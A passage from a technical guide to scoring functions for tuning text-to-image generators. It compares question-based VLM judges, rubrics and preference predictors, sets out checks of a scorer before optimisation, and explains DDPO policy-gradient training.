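2. It writes two questions about each element. For "three", they are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the choices for the latter.
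3. A text-only model answers the questions from the prompt, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the picture.

The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

$$r(x, c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[A_i^{\text{image}} = A_i\big]$$

If all six questions survive and the picture shows two dogs, both counting questions come out wrong and the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

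On the 800 images, TIFA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.60 with mPLUG, the best of five question-answering models, and 0.49 with the worst. To see where the errors came from, Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions. mPLUG's answers matched theirs 84.5% of the time. More than three-quarters of mPLUG's wrong answers were due to errors in the picture.

The comparison somewhat favours TIFA because the guidelines told raters to base their score on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts. Raters who judged the picture as a whole might have agreed with TIFA less.

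### The probability of "yes"

Some prompts don't split well. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", from which one question-writing method produced "is the someone happy?" Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question and uses the probability that the VLM assigns to the answer "Yes":

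$$r(x, c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x,\ q(c))$$

For the prompt "The moon is over the cow", q(c) is 'Does this figure show "The moon is over the cow"?', followed by a request to answer yes or no. Because the score is a probability, two imperfect pictures can get different scores even if the VLM would answer "no" to both. PromptEcho works similarly, scoring a picture by the probability of the prompt's own words.

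The single question helps most with word order. Winoground tests this by pairing two images with two captions that use the same words in different orders. On its strictest measure, which requires every match within an item to be right, people score 85.5% and random guessing scores 16.7%. Lin and colleagues measured 7.8% for CLIPScore, 6.8% for PickScore and 4.0% for HPSv2.

The best scorer in "Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation" is CLIP-FlanT5, a model built for the paper by joining an image encoder to a language model and fine-tuning the result on 665,000 examples, mostly questions and answers about images. These examples contain no human preferences between generated pictures, so CLIP-FlanT5 isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but it was trained with scoring in mind.

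Newer VLMs have made that step unnecessary. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared both approaches on TIFA's 800 images, using five open models without fine-tuning. In the question approach, each model wrote, filtered and answered its own questions. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings.

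| Frozen VLM | Averaging answers to questions | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.587 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.579 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.607 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.658 | 0.746 |

Two of the frozen models beat CLIP-FlanT5, which reached 0.707 in the same comparison. The single question did better than the pipeline for every model except Molmo, and it needs only one pass through the model. CLIPScore reached 0.276. Hu and colleagues reported 0.33 for the same version of CLIP, but Chen and colleagues used ratings from a later paper, so a gap of a few hundredths between papers means little.

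Question-splitting has a weakness that these ratings hardly reveal. Most recent versions expect "yes" to every question. For "a street with no cars", a language model may well ask "are there cars?", and a correct picture then loses points for the answer "no". Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, fixed this by having the VLM answer each question twice, from the picture and from the prompt alone, and scoring the agreement between the answers:

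$$a_k = p_k^{\text{image}}(\text{yes})\, p_k^{\text{text}}(\text{yes}) + p_k^{\text{image}}(\text{no})\, p_k^{\text{text}}(\text{no})$$

If the VLM gives "no" a probability of 0.97 from the picture and 0.98 from the prompt, with the rest on "yes", the agreement score is 0.95, while a rule that expects "yes" gives 0.03. On a test of negated captions, replacing that rule with the agreement score raised accuracy from 19% to 88% with the same VLM and questions. VQAScore reached 85% because its question keeps the word "no".

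DEPICT gives less weight to questions that the prompt doesn't clearly answer, and averages the result with VQAScore. With the VLM Qwen3.5-27B, its correlation on TIFA's images was 0.780, compared with 0.762 for expecting the answer "yes" and 0.737 for VQAScore. The 0.018 difference between DEPICT and expecting "yes" is within the statistical uncertainty.

Agreement with the words of the prompt can still be the wrong target when the prompt is a metaphor. For "my lawyer is a shark", the questions written to check the image will probably include whether it shows a shark, so a picture of a shark in a courtroom would pass. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scores images for such prompts with questions about roles: whether the intended subject is visible, and whether the thing it is compared to is absent.

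### Grading against a written rubric

A rubric is a list of written rules, and the VLM judges the picture against each one. The score is a weighted sum:

$$r(x, c) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, P(\text{"yes"} \mid x, c, \rho_j)$$

where $\rho_j$ is a rule and $w_j$ its weight. The simplest version uses equal weights and writes new rules for each prompt. RubricRL, a method from 2025, does this: "three red apples" might produce a rule about the number, one about the colour and one about where the apples are. This is close to TIFA, and nobody has to compare images.

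A rubric can also cover things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as lighting or malformed hands, and then somebody has to decide how much each one matters. *AutoRubric-T2I* settles this with human preferences. A commercial VLM, Gemini-3-Flash, looks at pairs of images, explains why people preferred one of them, and turns the explanations into general rules. A frozen Qwen3-VL-8B then scores both images under every rule. If $\Delta s_j^{(i)}$ is the difference between the two scores for pair i under rule j, and $z^{(i)}$ is 1 when people preferred the first image and −1 otherwise, the weights minimise

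$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sigma\Big(z^{(i)} \sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_j^{(i)}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The λ term pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights, looks for pairs that these rules rank wrongly, and has Gemini write new rules from those failures. It repeats this process for ten rounds.

*AutoRubric-T2I* changes no neural network, but it does train a very small reward model with up to 20 adjustable parameters. The first term of its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, fitted to 256 human comparisons, and it uses additional held-out comparisons to pick the best round. PickScore and HPSv2 needed between 137,000 and 798,000 comparisons.

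Unlike those predictors, the resulting rubric can be read. In one learned rubric, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, asks for realistic and sophisticated lighting. Three rules require the objects that the prompt asks for, and their weights add up to 0.62. If the judge's confidence that the picture meets the lighting rule rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the picture's score rises by 0.61, nearly as much as it could gain from those three rules together. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above correct text and object counts when the picture is much more attractive. A developer who needs exact object counts would do well to delete that rule. It probably describes fairly well how people vote, which is a reason to be cautious about using votes as a target.

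The evidence that the rules help comes partly from MMRB2, a set of 1,000 expert comparisons between images from recent generators. When Qwen3-VL-8B graded each image separately without rules, it picked the experts' choice in 26.5% of pairs. With the learned rules, it did so in 62.5%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the judge without rules scored 58.0% when ties counted as half. That score implies that it gave both images the same grade in about 63% of pairs, so the rules mainly broke ties. Breaking ties is still valuable for tuning, which depends on differences between scores.

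*AutoRubric-T2I* then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, changing only the source of the score. TIIF and UniGenBench++ test how well images follow short and long instructions. The results are percentages.

| Score used in tuning | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
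| Rules learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules learned from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The rules beat the corresponding predictor in every column, though the gain over the original generator is under two points on UniGenBench++'s short prompts. The spelling score on those prompts hardly changed, rising from 15.5% to 16.7% with one set of rules and falling to 14.1% with the other. In a human test, 30 graduate students chose among four generators and picked the rubric-tuned one 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They all saw the same 20 prompts, so the result depends more on those prompts than the total of 600 votes suggests.

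### Training the judge as well

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, train the VLM itself. Their verifier splits a prompt into K yes-or-no questions and returns the share that the image satisfies, much as TIFA does. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to split prompts the way another model, Seed1.8, does, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to individual questions and accurate overall scores. The verifier is frozen before it scores the generator's images, but it is still a trained reward model.

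They also give an argument for partial credit that applies to untrained judges too. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a generated picture satisfies exactly k of the K questions, and take two pictures that satisfy different numbers. A score equal to the share always ranks them correctly, provided the answers are right. A pass-or-fail score ranks them correctly only when one of them is perfect, which happens with probability

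$$\frac{2 q_K (1 - q_K)}{1 - \sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

Suppose a prompt gives four questions, and 10% of pictures satisfy one, 30% two, 40% three and 20% all four. The formula gives 0.32/0.70, so pass-or-fail scoring ranks only 46% of the pairs with unequal counts and treats the rest as ties.

Tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.77. The same model reached 0.68 when tuned with scores from a pass-or-fail verifier and 0.73 with scores from UnifiedReward, another trained evaluator. FLUX.1-dev, a larger open generator, rose from 0.68 to 0.79 overall and from 0.61 to 0.77 on counting. GenEval relies on an object detector that was not used in the tuning, so these gains are more believable than a rise in the verifier's own score would be.

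The comparison can't show how much the verifier's training contributed, because it has no run in which an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B answers the same kind of questions. On a separate test of visual judgement, training raised the model's accuracy only from 65.4% to 68.4%, so a good part of the benefit may come from partial credit, which a frozen judge can also provide.

### Preference predictors that somebody else trained

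With PickScore or the LAION aesthetics predictor, the developer trains nothing and writes no questions. Most of the older predictors build on CLIP, which has an image encoder f and a text encoder g:

$$r_{\text{CLIP}}(x, c) = \cos\big(f(x),\, g(c)\big), \qquad r_{\text{LAION}}(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

CLIPScore uses CLIP's encoders without further training. They were trained to match images with captions, not on human ratings, so CLIPScore predicts relevance rather than preference. It treats a prompt largely as an unordered collection of words, and confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". PickScore and HPSv2 compute the score the same way but fine-tune the encoders on human choices between images. The LAION predictor is a weighted sum of image features, fitted to ratings of the image alone. It doesn't use the prompt, so it doesn't penalize a beautiful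 picture of the wrong animal.

Ramos and colleagues compared these predictors with frozen VLMs on three sets of human ratings of how well images match their prompts. The figures are Spearman correlations.

| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | TIFA's images | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| ImageReward | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| PickScore | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| DynEval-4B (VLM fine-tuned as an evaluator) | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
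| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore with frozen Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| VQAScore with frozen Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT with frozen Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

PickScore's position slightly understates how good it is, because it predicts which image people like, and matching the prompt is only part of that. On MMRB2, where experts chose between whole images and random guessing would get 50%, the gap is much smaller. PickScore gets 57.4%, while HPSv3 and an unaided Qwen3-VL-8B that sees both images at once each get 59.4%.

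These predictors are most accurate on data similar to their training data. HPSv3 agrees with people on 74.0% of the pairs in its own test set, nearly 15 points more than on MMRB2. Replacing a VLM with a newer one is easy and usually helps, although the table shows one case where it didn't. PickScore has to be retrained to reflect different human judgements.

The highest-rated images in LAION's data were mostly artworks, and when Black and colleagues tuned a generator against the predictor, its animals changed from realistic images to artistic drawings. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports a similar case with HPSv3. The prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

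### Choosing between a narrow rule and a broad judge

The main reason to use a VLM is that it can at least attempt any prompt, but its answers may not be good. Hu and colleagues warn that question-answering models may fail on anime and abstract art, and the rubric-tuned generators made little progress on spelling in UniGenBench++. For a generator that has to spell, it is more direct to use a text reader and measure the edit distance between its output and the requested text.

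A single "yes" probability from a small VLM takes far less computation than TIFA's questions or the learned rubric, which is another good reason to try it first. JPEG compression takes milliseconds, while mPLUG took 1.6 seconds to answer TIFA's questions about one image on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, the 50,000 images in a run like Black and colleagues' would take 22 hours if processed one at a time. The learned rubric needs 20 VLM calls per image, and *AutoRubric-T2I* puts its computation at roughly 3,400 times that of a CLIP-based predictor.

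Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, but a VLM's are harder to trace. If a question-answering model is right 84.5% of the time, as mPLUG was, and its mistakes are independent, it will answer all six questions about a flawless picture correctly only 36% of the time. Random mistakes like these average out over many pictures, but a judge that always miscounts crowded scenes pushes the generator in the same wrong direction with every picture of a crowd. The correlations also overstate how well a judge can work during tuning. They cover images from generators of very different quality, whereas tuning compares pictures that one generator made for one prompt, which are often nearly alike. The correlations also don't show whether a VLM notices a visibly broken picture, because Hu and colleagues told their raters to ignore quality.

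A generator can easily game a narrow rule, but a developer can often list the ways in advance, such as drawing a headless sheep that still counts as a sheep. The weaknesses of a VLM are harder to list because it responds to style and context as well as content. It also reads text, so a generator may be able to raise its score by writing the answer into the picture. A rule is therefore the better choice when it captures most of what the developer wants, as with spelling or the number of common objects. No such rule exists for "a dolphin riding a bike", so a sensible starting point is to use a current VLM's probability of "yes" as the score, with separate questions for details it tends to miss.

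## Testing a feedback function before optimising against it

Using a text reader or a frozen VLM instead of fitting a reward model eliminates some errors. Others remain because the text reader and the VLM are also trained models, and because every scoring rule leaves something out. A few days of checking before training can find many of these remaining errors.

### Errors with and without a trained reward

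A reward model has to learn from contradictory labels, because people often disagree about images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) cites agreement between annotators as low as 73%. A program that scores spelling by counting the edits between, say, OPNE and OPEN uses no labels, so it avoids this noise. The gain may be modest, though. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a method that tunes generators on pairwise comparisons, reversed each comparison with a probability of 10% to imitate human disagreement and still beat the methods that score images one at a time.

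Some disagreement reflects real ambiguity, which a program doesn't remove. Lee and colleagues let labellers skip images that were hard to judge. The labellers skipped 8.8% of the images for colour prompts, 4.6% for counting prompts and none for background prompts. The rate may have been highest for colour because a dog, for example, can be partly green. GenEval's colour check returns one colour name for such a dog and doesn't flag the case as doubtful.

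The need for large numbers of human labels also disappears. To add a property such as spelling, Lee and colleagues would have had to collect new labels on top of their set of about 27,000 labelled images. The judge model in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) was trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by eighty annotators from art academies, with at least three reviews per image.

Preference labels also go out of date. According to *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), ImageReward and PickScore struggle with the output of modern generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) argues that no single scoring function can be the best ranker for both old and new generators, because their images differ so much in quality. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) adds that preference datasets usually take images straight from generators without quality control. A detector has no preference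 labels to go out of date.

But the detector's training data can become outdated as generators' images change, so this error partly comes back in another form. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge images from eight generators on GenEval's prompts, with three annotators per image. When GenEval came out, it agreed with people on 83% of images. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, GenEval's overall score is still close to the human score (44.8% against 42.5%). For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, the same detector and rules produce a score of 75.4%, while the human score is 93.1%.

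VLMs also become less reliable at judging images as newer generators appear. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model separated correct from incorrect images well for generators older than itself, but less well for newer ones. Asking about every object, attribute and relation separately reduced the decline, though Kamath and colleagues expect that it could still appear over a longer period.

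A frozen VLM also keeps its visual reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* found that fine-tuning a VLM on human preferences erodes this ability, so training a judge can make it worse at checking what an image shows.

| Source of error | Reward model fitted for the job | Frozen preference predictor | Detector or text reader with a rule | Frozen VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
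| People disagree about which image is better | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Too few human comparisons | Yes | Yes, for unfamiliar kinds of image | No | No |
| Preference labels from older generators | Only if the developer reuses old labels | Yes | No | No |
| Mistakes about what the image shows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General training data older than the generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qualities outside the score | Fewer | Fewer | Nearly everything but the rule's target | Whatever the question omits |

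The last row is the best argument for a trained reward. Nobody has written a formula for good composition, so Ban and colleagues use their preference model to capture it, along with visual quality and aesthetics. A preference model can learn from votes what voters couldn't have put into words. It may not have learned to detect a badly broken picture, but a developer can test that directly.

### A test with broken images

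Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had visible damage, such as a distorted object or two objects merged together. Eight existing scorers rated every image. A scorer got 1 point when it gave the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50.

| Scorer | What it is | Clean image higher | Tie | Broken image higher | Average |
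|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Preference predictor | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | VLM fine-tuned as an evaluator | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector that takes descriptions in words | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | VLM fine-tuned to check images against prompts | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | Preference predictor | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | Predictor of image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
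| LAION aesthetics predictor | Predictor of ratings | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | Predictor of image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The aesthetics predictor and MANIQA are below it, so they tended to score the broken image higher. MANIQA's result is the most surprising, since it is designed solely to judge image quality.

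Grounding DINO and HPS got similar results, 0.58 and 0.53, for different reasons. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still detects a bent chair as a chair. In the other 59 pairs, it scored the clean image higher 46 times. HPS never tied, and it scored the broken image higher nearly half the time. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the detector gave both images 0.9, while HPS gave the clean one 0.227 and the broken one 0.290.

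These two failures affect tuning differently. A tie puts no pressure on the generator in either direction, so the generator can learn to break objects if that improves the count. A preference predictor always applies some pressure, but in this test its direction was close to random with regard to damage. Neither kind of scorer prevented this damage when Hong and colleagues trained generators against them.

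So the test gives no reason to prefer rules to trained rewards in general. The best scorer of the eight is a trained preference predictor, and it still got 62 pairs wrong. The result is also a little unfair to HPS. The human labels record which image had damage, not which one people would prefer, and someone might well prefer a vivid picture with a bent tennis racket to a dull one with a straight racket. The sample is small, and Hong and colleagues assembled it partly to show the need for their own damage detector. But a developer can easily repeat the test with images from another generator, and the results would be more informative than the published averages.

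### How often an accepted image is correct

A scorer can be accurate and still give most of its rewards to wrong images. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct images and 5% of wrong ones, and let π be the share of the generator's images that are correct. The share of accepted images that are correct is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)}$$

A scorer that is 95% accurate on both correct and wrong images can still accept mostly wrong ones when the generator rarely succeeds. If the generator succeeds on 20% of 10,000 images, the scorer accepts 1,900 of the 2,000 correct images and 400 of the 8,000 wrong ones, so 83% of accepted images are correct. On harder prompts the generator may succeed only 1% of the time. The same scorer then accepts 95 of the 100 correct images and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16% of accepted images are correct.

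The scorer is still useful on the harder prompts, because picking an accepted image raises the chance of a correct one from 1% to 16%. Tuning can also work if the wrong acceptances are random, since a correct image earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.05. But tuning can fail if the scorer always accepts a particular kind of wrong image, because that kind earns 1, slightly more than a correct image. If all 495 wrong acceptances are of this kind, the generator produces about five of them for every correct image that the scorer accepts, so it will probably learn to make them first.

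Hard prompts therefore require a much stricter scorer. When the generator succeeds 1% of the time, the scorer can accept only about 0.2% of wrong images if 83% of accepted images are to be correct. Showing that it meets this standard takes a lot of labelling, because even accepting none of 1,500 wrong images only just supports a rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic works in reverse for strong generators. If 99% of images are correct, so are 84% of the images that the scorer rejects. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for checking generated images and editing or replacing the failures, found something similar with GenEval. GenEval passed 90% of the method's output, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 images that GenEval had rejected (84%) to be correct. GenEval's stated reasons included "Baseball bat not found" and "Only three microwaves counted". The audit covered only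 rejected images and its judge was another model, so it doesn't give GenEval's overall error rate. It does show that a generator tuned against GenEval at this level would be learning largely from false rejections.

### Labelling the highest-scoring images

The first check is to label some high-scoring images by hand. The developer generates images for the training prompts with the generator to be tuned, sorts them by score, and samples from roughly the top tenth. These images matter most because tuning makes images like them more common.

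Kamath and colleagues offer a good procedure. Their annotators answered yes or no to whether each image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Only the first answer counted, but asking both questions helped annotators judge the two separately. The second answer is also useful for testing a feedback function because it shows how many high-scoring images contain malformed objects. Three people labelled each image and the majority decided. All three agreed on 85.1% of images.

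One overall accuracy figure isn't enough to test a feedback function. *Pref-GRPO* checked its VLM evaluator on 400 items, 40 for each of ten skills, and compared its accuracy with how often people agreed with each other. On rendered text, the VLM matched the majority 84% of the time and people agreed with each other 88% of the time, so the VLM had little room to improve on that skill. The VLM reviewer that supplied the training signal in *Generation Navigator* (2026) agreed with people on about 70.3% of pairs in which neither side called a tie. *Generation Navigator* describes that as usable, but the reviewer disagreed with people on nearly a third of those pairs.

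Developers should also check whether a feedback function's accuracy changes between versions of a generator. *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of how faster versions of generators change colours and backgrounds, had people label 300 images from an original generator and two accelerated ones. Its colour classifier was right on 93.3% of the clear cases for the original and on 89.5% and 90.7% for the faster versions. The 3.8-point difference between the original and the first faster version has a 95% interval from −4.6 to 12.0. This is consistent with no drop in accuracy or a sizeable one, so a developer who needs to detect a drop should label more images. Across all three versions, the classifier was right on 91.2% of clear cases, but on only 79.3% of all images when doubtful ones counted as failures.

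The optimisation run shouldn't start if fewer than half of the top-scoring images are correct for the prompts it is meant to improve, though that cut-off is a matter of judgement. A stronger reason not to start is that the wrong images look alike, such as when they all show the same deformed giraffe, because the generator can learn to produce that giraffe.

### Ties and prompts that always fail

The next step is to generate perhaps eight images per prompt and count the ties, which give tuning nothing to learn from. With a pass-or-fail score, some ties are unavoidable. If each image passes with probability p, all eight get the same score with probability

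$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99 or 0.01.

A VLM's scores may differ only in the third decimal place, which is nearly a tie. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared several frozen VLMs as judges on the same evaluation set. Qwen3-VL-8B gave an average score of 0.971 out of 1, while the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B gave 0.850. The smaller model's scores left little room to distinguish an acceptable image from a very good one.

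Small differences in score may also be noise. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) tested scorers on inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture, so the candidates are nearly alike. It used each scorer to pick the best and worst candidates, then trained the generator on those pairs. Generators trained on pairs chosen by CLIPScore or VQAScore sometimes scored lower on that same scorer than the untuned generator did. *Follow-Your-Preference* attributes this to CLIPScore's coarse training and VQAScore's simple question. A quick way to measure the noise is to shift each image by a few pixels and score it again. If this changes the score about as much as switching to another image for the same prompt, the scorer is too noisy to train against.

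Two correct images should get the same score, so the developer also needs to look at some tied pairs. If people can easily tell which image in a tied pair is better, the score needs a second part, such as a penalty for visible damage.

Prompts for which every image scores zero need a separate check, because either the generator or the scorer may be at fault. Marjit and colleagues document cases where GenEval's detector misses plainly visible objects, both in generated images and in a real photograph. The detector also fails on artistic styles that were rare or absent in its training data. These are selected examples from a paper that proposes a competing evaluator, so they don't show how often the detector fails.

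An easy way to test a feedback function is to use it to score a few real photographs that fit the prompt. If the photographs also get zero, improving the generator won't help. Kamath and colleagues describe two such cases. In the photographs used to train GenEval's detector, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them, and GenEval found no dining table in a recent generator's picture of one. For a suitcase under a table, the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the position rule would probably reject a correct image.

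Leaving such prompts in can do harm, because if one image in a hundred happens to show the table from above and passes, tuning will reward the camera angle. The developer should drop these prompts or change the scorer. If they make up most of the prompts for a skill the run is supposed to improve, the developer should delay the run until there is a better scorer.

### Deliberate cheats

The developer can also deliberately make bad images in an image editor and score them alongside ordinary ones. For the prompt "four giraffes", one cheat is to write a large "4" on a picture of a single giraffe, which may raise the score from a VLM that reads text. Another is to paste three copies of the same giraffe into the sky, which a detector should count as four giraffes. For the OPEN sign, black letters on a blank white page get full marks from a text reader. A plain background is also a useful test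 for object prompts, because it makes objects easier to detect and removes everything else the picture should contain.

A generator can learn only from images it sometimes produces, so a high-scoring cheat isn't always a reason to stop. The generator may never produce pasted giraffes with hard white edges, but it very likely will produce flat lettering on an empty background, which is close to what many generators already draw. If a cheat scores as well as a correct image and something similar appears among a few hundred ordinary samples, the developer should fix the score before tuning. Otherwise, the developer should watch for the cheat during the run, because tuning can make rare images common.

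### A second detector

The last check is to score the same images with a second detector or VLM, preferably one with different training data. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this in its evaluation by having Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B answer the same questions about each image.

A second scorer can help a great deal on hard prompts. Suppose that each scorer accepts 95% of correct images and 5% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes are independent. They will both accept 90.25% of correct images and 0.25% of wrong ones. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time, 78% of the images that both accept are correct, compared with 16% for one scorer alone. If the two always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 16%. Real scorers fall somewhere in between, and the developer can estimate where by counting how many of the first scorer's wrong acceptances in the hand-labelled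 images the second one also accepts.

Agreement between two detectors doesn't prove that an image is good. Both will count a headless sheep as a sheep, and both may fail on a style that is rare in photographs, so two different kinds of scorer are usually more informative than two similar detectors. Marjit and colleagues compared scores with human ratings on 1,200 images for GenEval's prompts. The correlation was 0.475 for GenEval's own detector-based check and 0.604 for the separate questions from *GenEval 2*, answered by an 8-billion-parameter VLM.

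The most useful images to label are those that the first scorer rates highly and the second rejects. If people agree with the second scorer on most of these images, the developer should switch scorers and repeat the earlier checks.

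## Changing the generator's weights using scores alone

Once a score has passed these checks, the developer can train the generator on it. A text reader might give a misspelled sign 0.5, but that score doesn't show which pixels to change. Policy gradient methods instead use the probability of each denoising step under the generator, which the developer knows exactly. They raise the probability of steps that led to high-scoring pictures and lower it for steps that led to low-scoring ones.

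### Why the score needs no gradient

A picture comes out of a chain of random draws, from the starting noise $x_T$ down to $x_0$. Changing the weights θ slightly doesn't change the score of any particular picture, only how often the generator makes it. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average score J is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

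The logarithm turns the product of step probabilities into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. The score r appears only as a multiplier, so a program that counts edits can supply it just as well as a neural network can.

Each step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known spread, so its term has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\sigma_t^2}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

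The numerator is the random part of the step. Suppose the network predicted 0.30 for one number in the array and the sampler drew 0.50. The update raises the prediction in that situation, towards 0.50, if the finished picture scores well, and lowers it if the score is negative.

One picture gives very weak evidence, because the draw of 0.50 may have had nothing to do with the spelling. Only the finished picture is scored, and every step in the chain gets that same score. It takes an average over many pictures to tell which steps matter, so these methods need tens of thousands of them.

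The method also depends on treating the steps separately, because nobody can directly calculate the probability that a diffusion model will produce a given picture. That would require adding up the probabilities of all the chains of draws that could lead to it.

### DDPO and weighted fine-tuning

Black and colleagues built two algorithms on this gradient and called them DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. The simpler one uses the formula unchanged. It generates 256 pictures, scores them, updates the weights once and then discards the pictures, because the formula holds only for pictures generated with the current weights.

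The second version gets four updates out of the same 256 pictures. It corrects for the changes in the weights since the generator made them:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c) \right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

If the first updates have made a step 1.2 times as probable as it was, the step counts 1.2 times. This correction becomes unreliable when the new generator differs much from the old one, so DDPO limits the change by clipping. With A as the rescaled score, each step contributes

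$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. When A is positive, the contribution stops growing once $\rho_t$ passes 1 + ε, and the step gives no further push. When A is negative, it stops at 1 − ε. A step that has moved in the wrong direction still gets corrected. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning.

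The main alternative in 2023 was *reward-weighted regression*. The generator makes pictures, and the developer runs ordinary denoising training on them, with more weight on the better ones:

$$w(x_0, c) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\big(\beta\, r(x_0, c)\big)$$

Here β sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Z rescales the weights. Filtered fine-tuning is a cruder version that keeps only the pictures scoring above a threshold and weights them equally. Lee and colleagues' tuning against their own reward model amounts to a single round of weighted training. Weighted and filtered training are both easy to add to existing training code, and neither needs step probabilities. But the denoising loss is only a bound on a picture's log-probability, so weighting it is only an approximate way to raise J.

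Black and colleagues compared DDPO with weighted training on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using three tasks that rewarded small files, large files and high ratings from the LAION aesthetics predictor. For the same number of scored pictures, both versions of DDPO scored higher than both versions of weighted training on all three tasks. The DDPO version with four updates did slightly better than the simple one.

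DDPO may have done better because it learned from fresher pictures, since it collected only 256 per round while weighted training collected 10,000. To test this, Black and colleagues reran weighted training with smaller, more frequent rounds. This improved results up to a point and then made them worse. Weighted training never reached DDPO's level, so the update itself must account for part of the difference.

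Most generators make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them to follow the prompt more closely. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, results deteriorated quickly after the first round, a problem that anyone who trains in several rounds is likely to meet. They suspect the fixed amount of exaggeration no longer suited the changed prediction. Training the combined prediction solved the problem.

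### Making a flow sampler random

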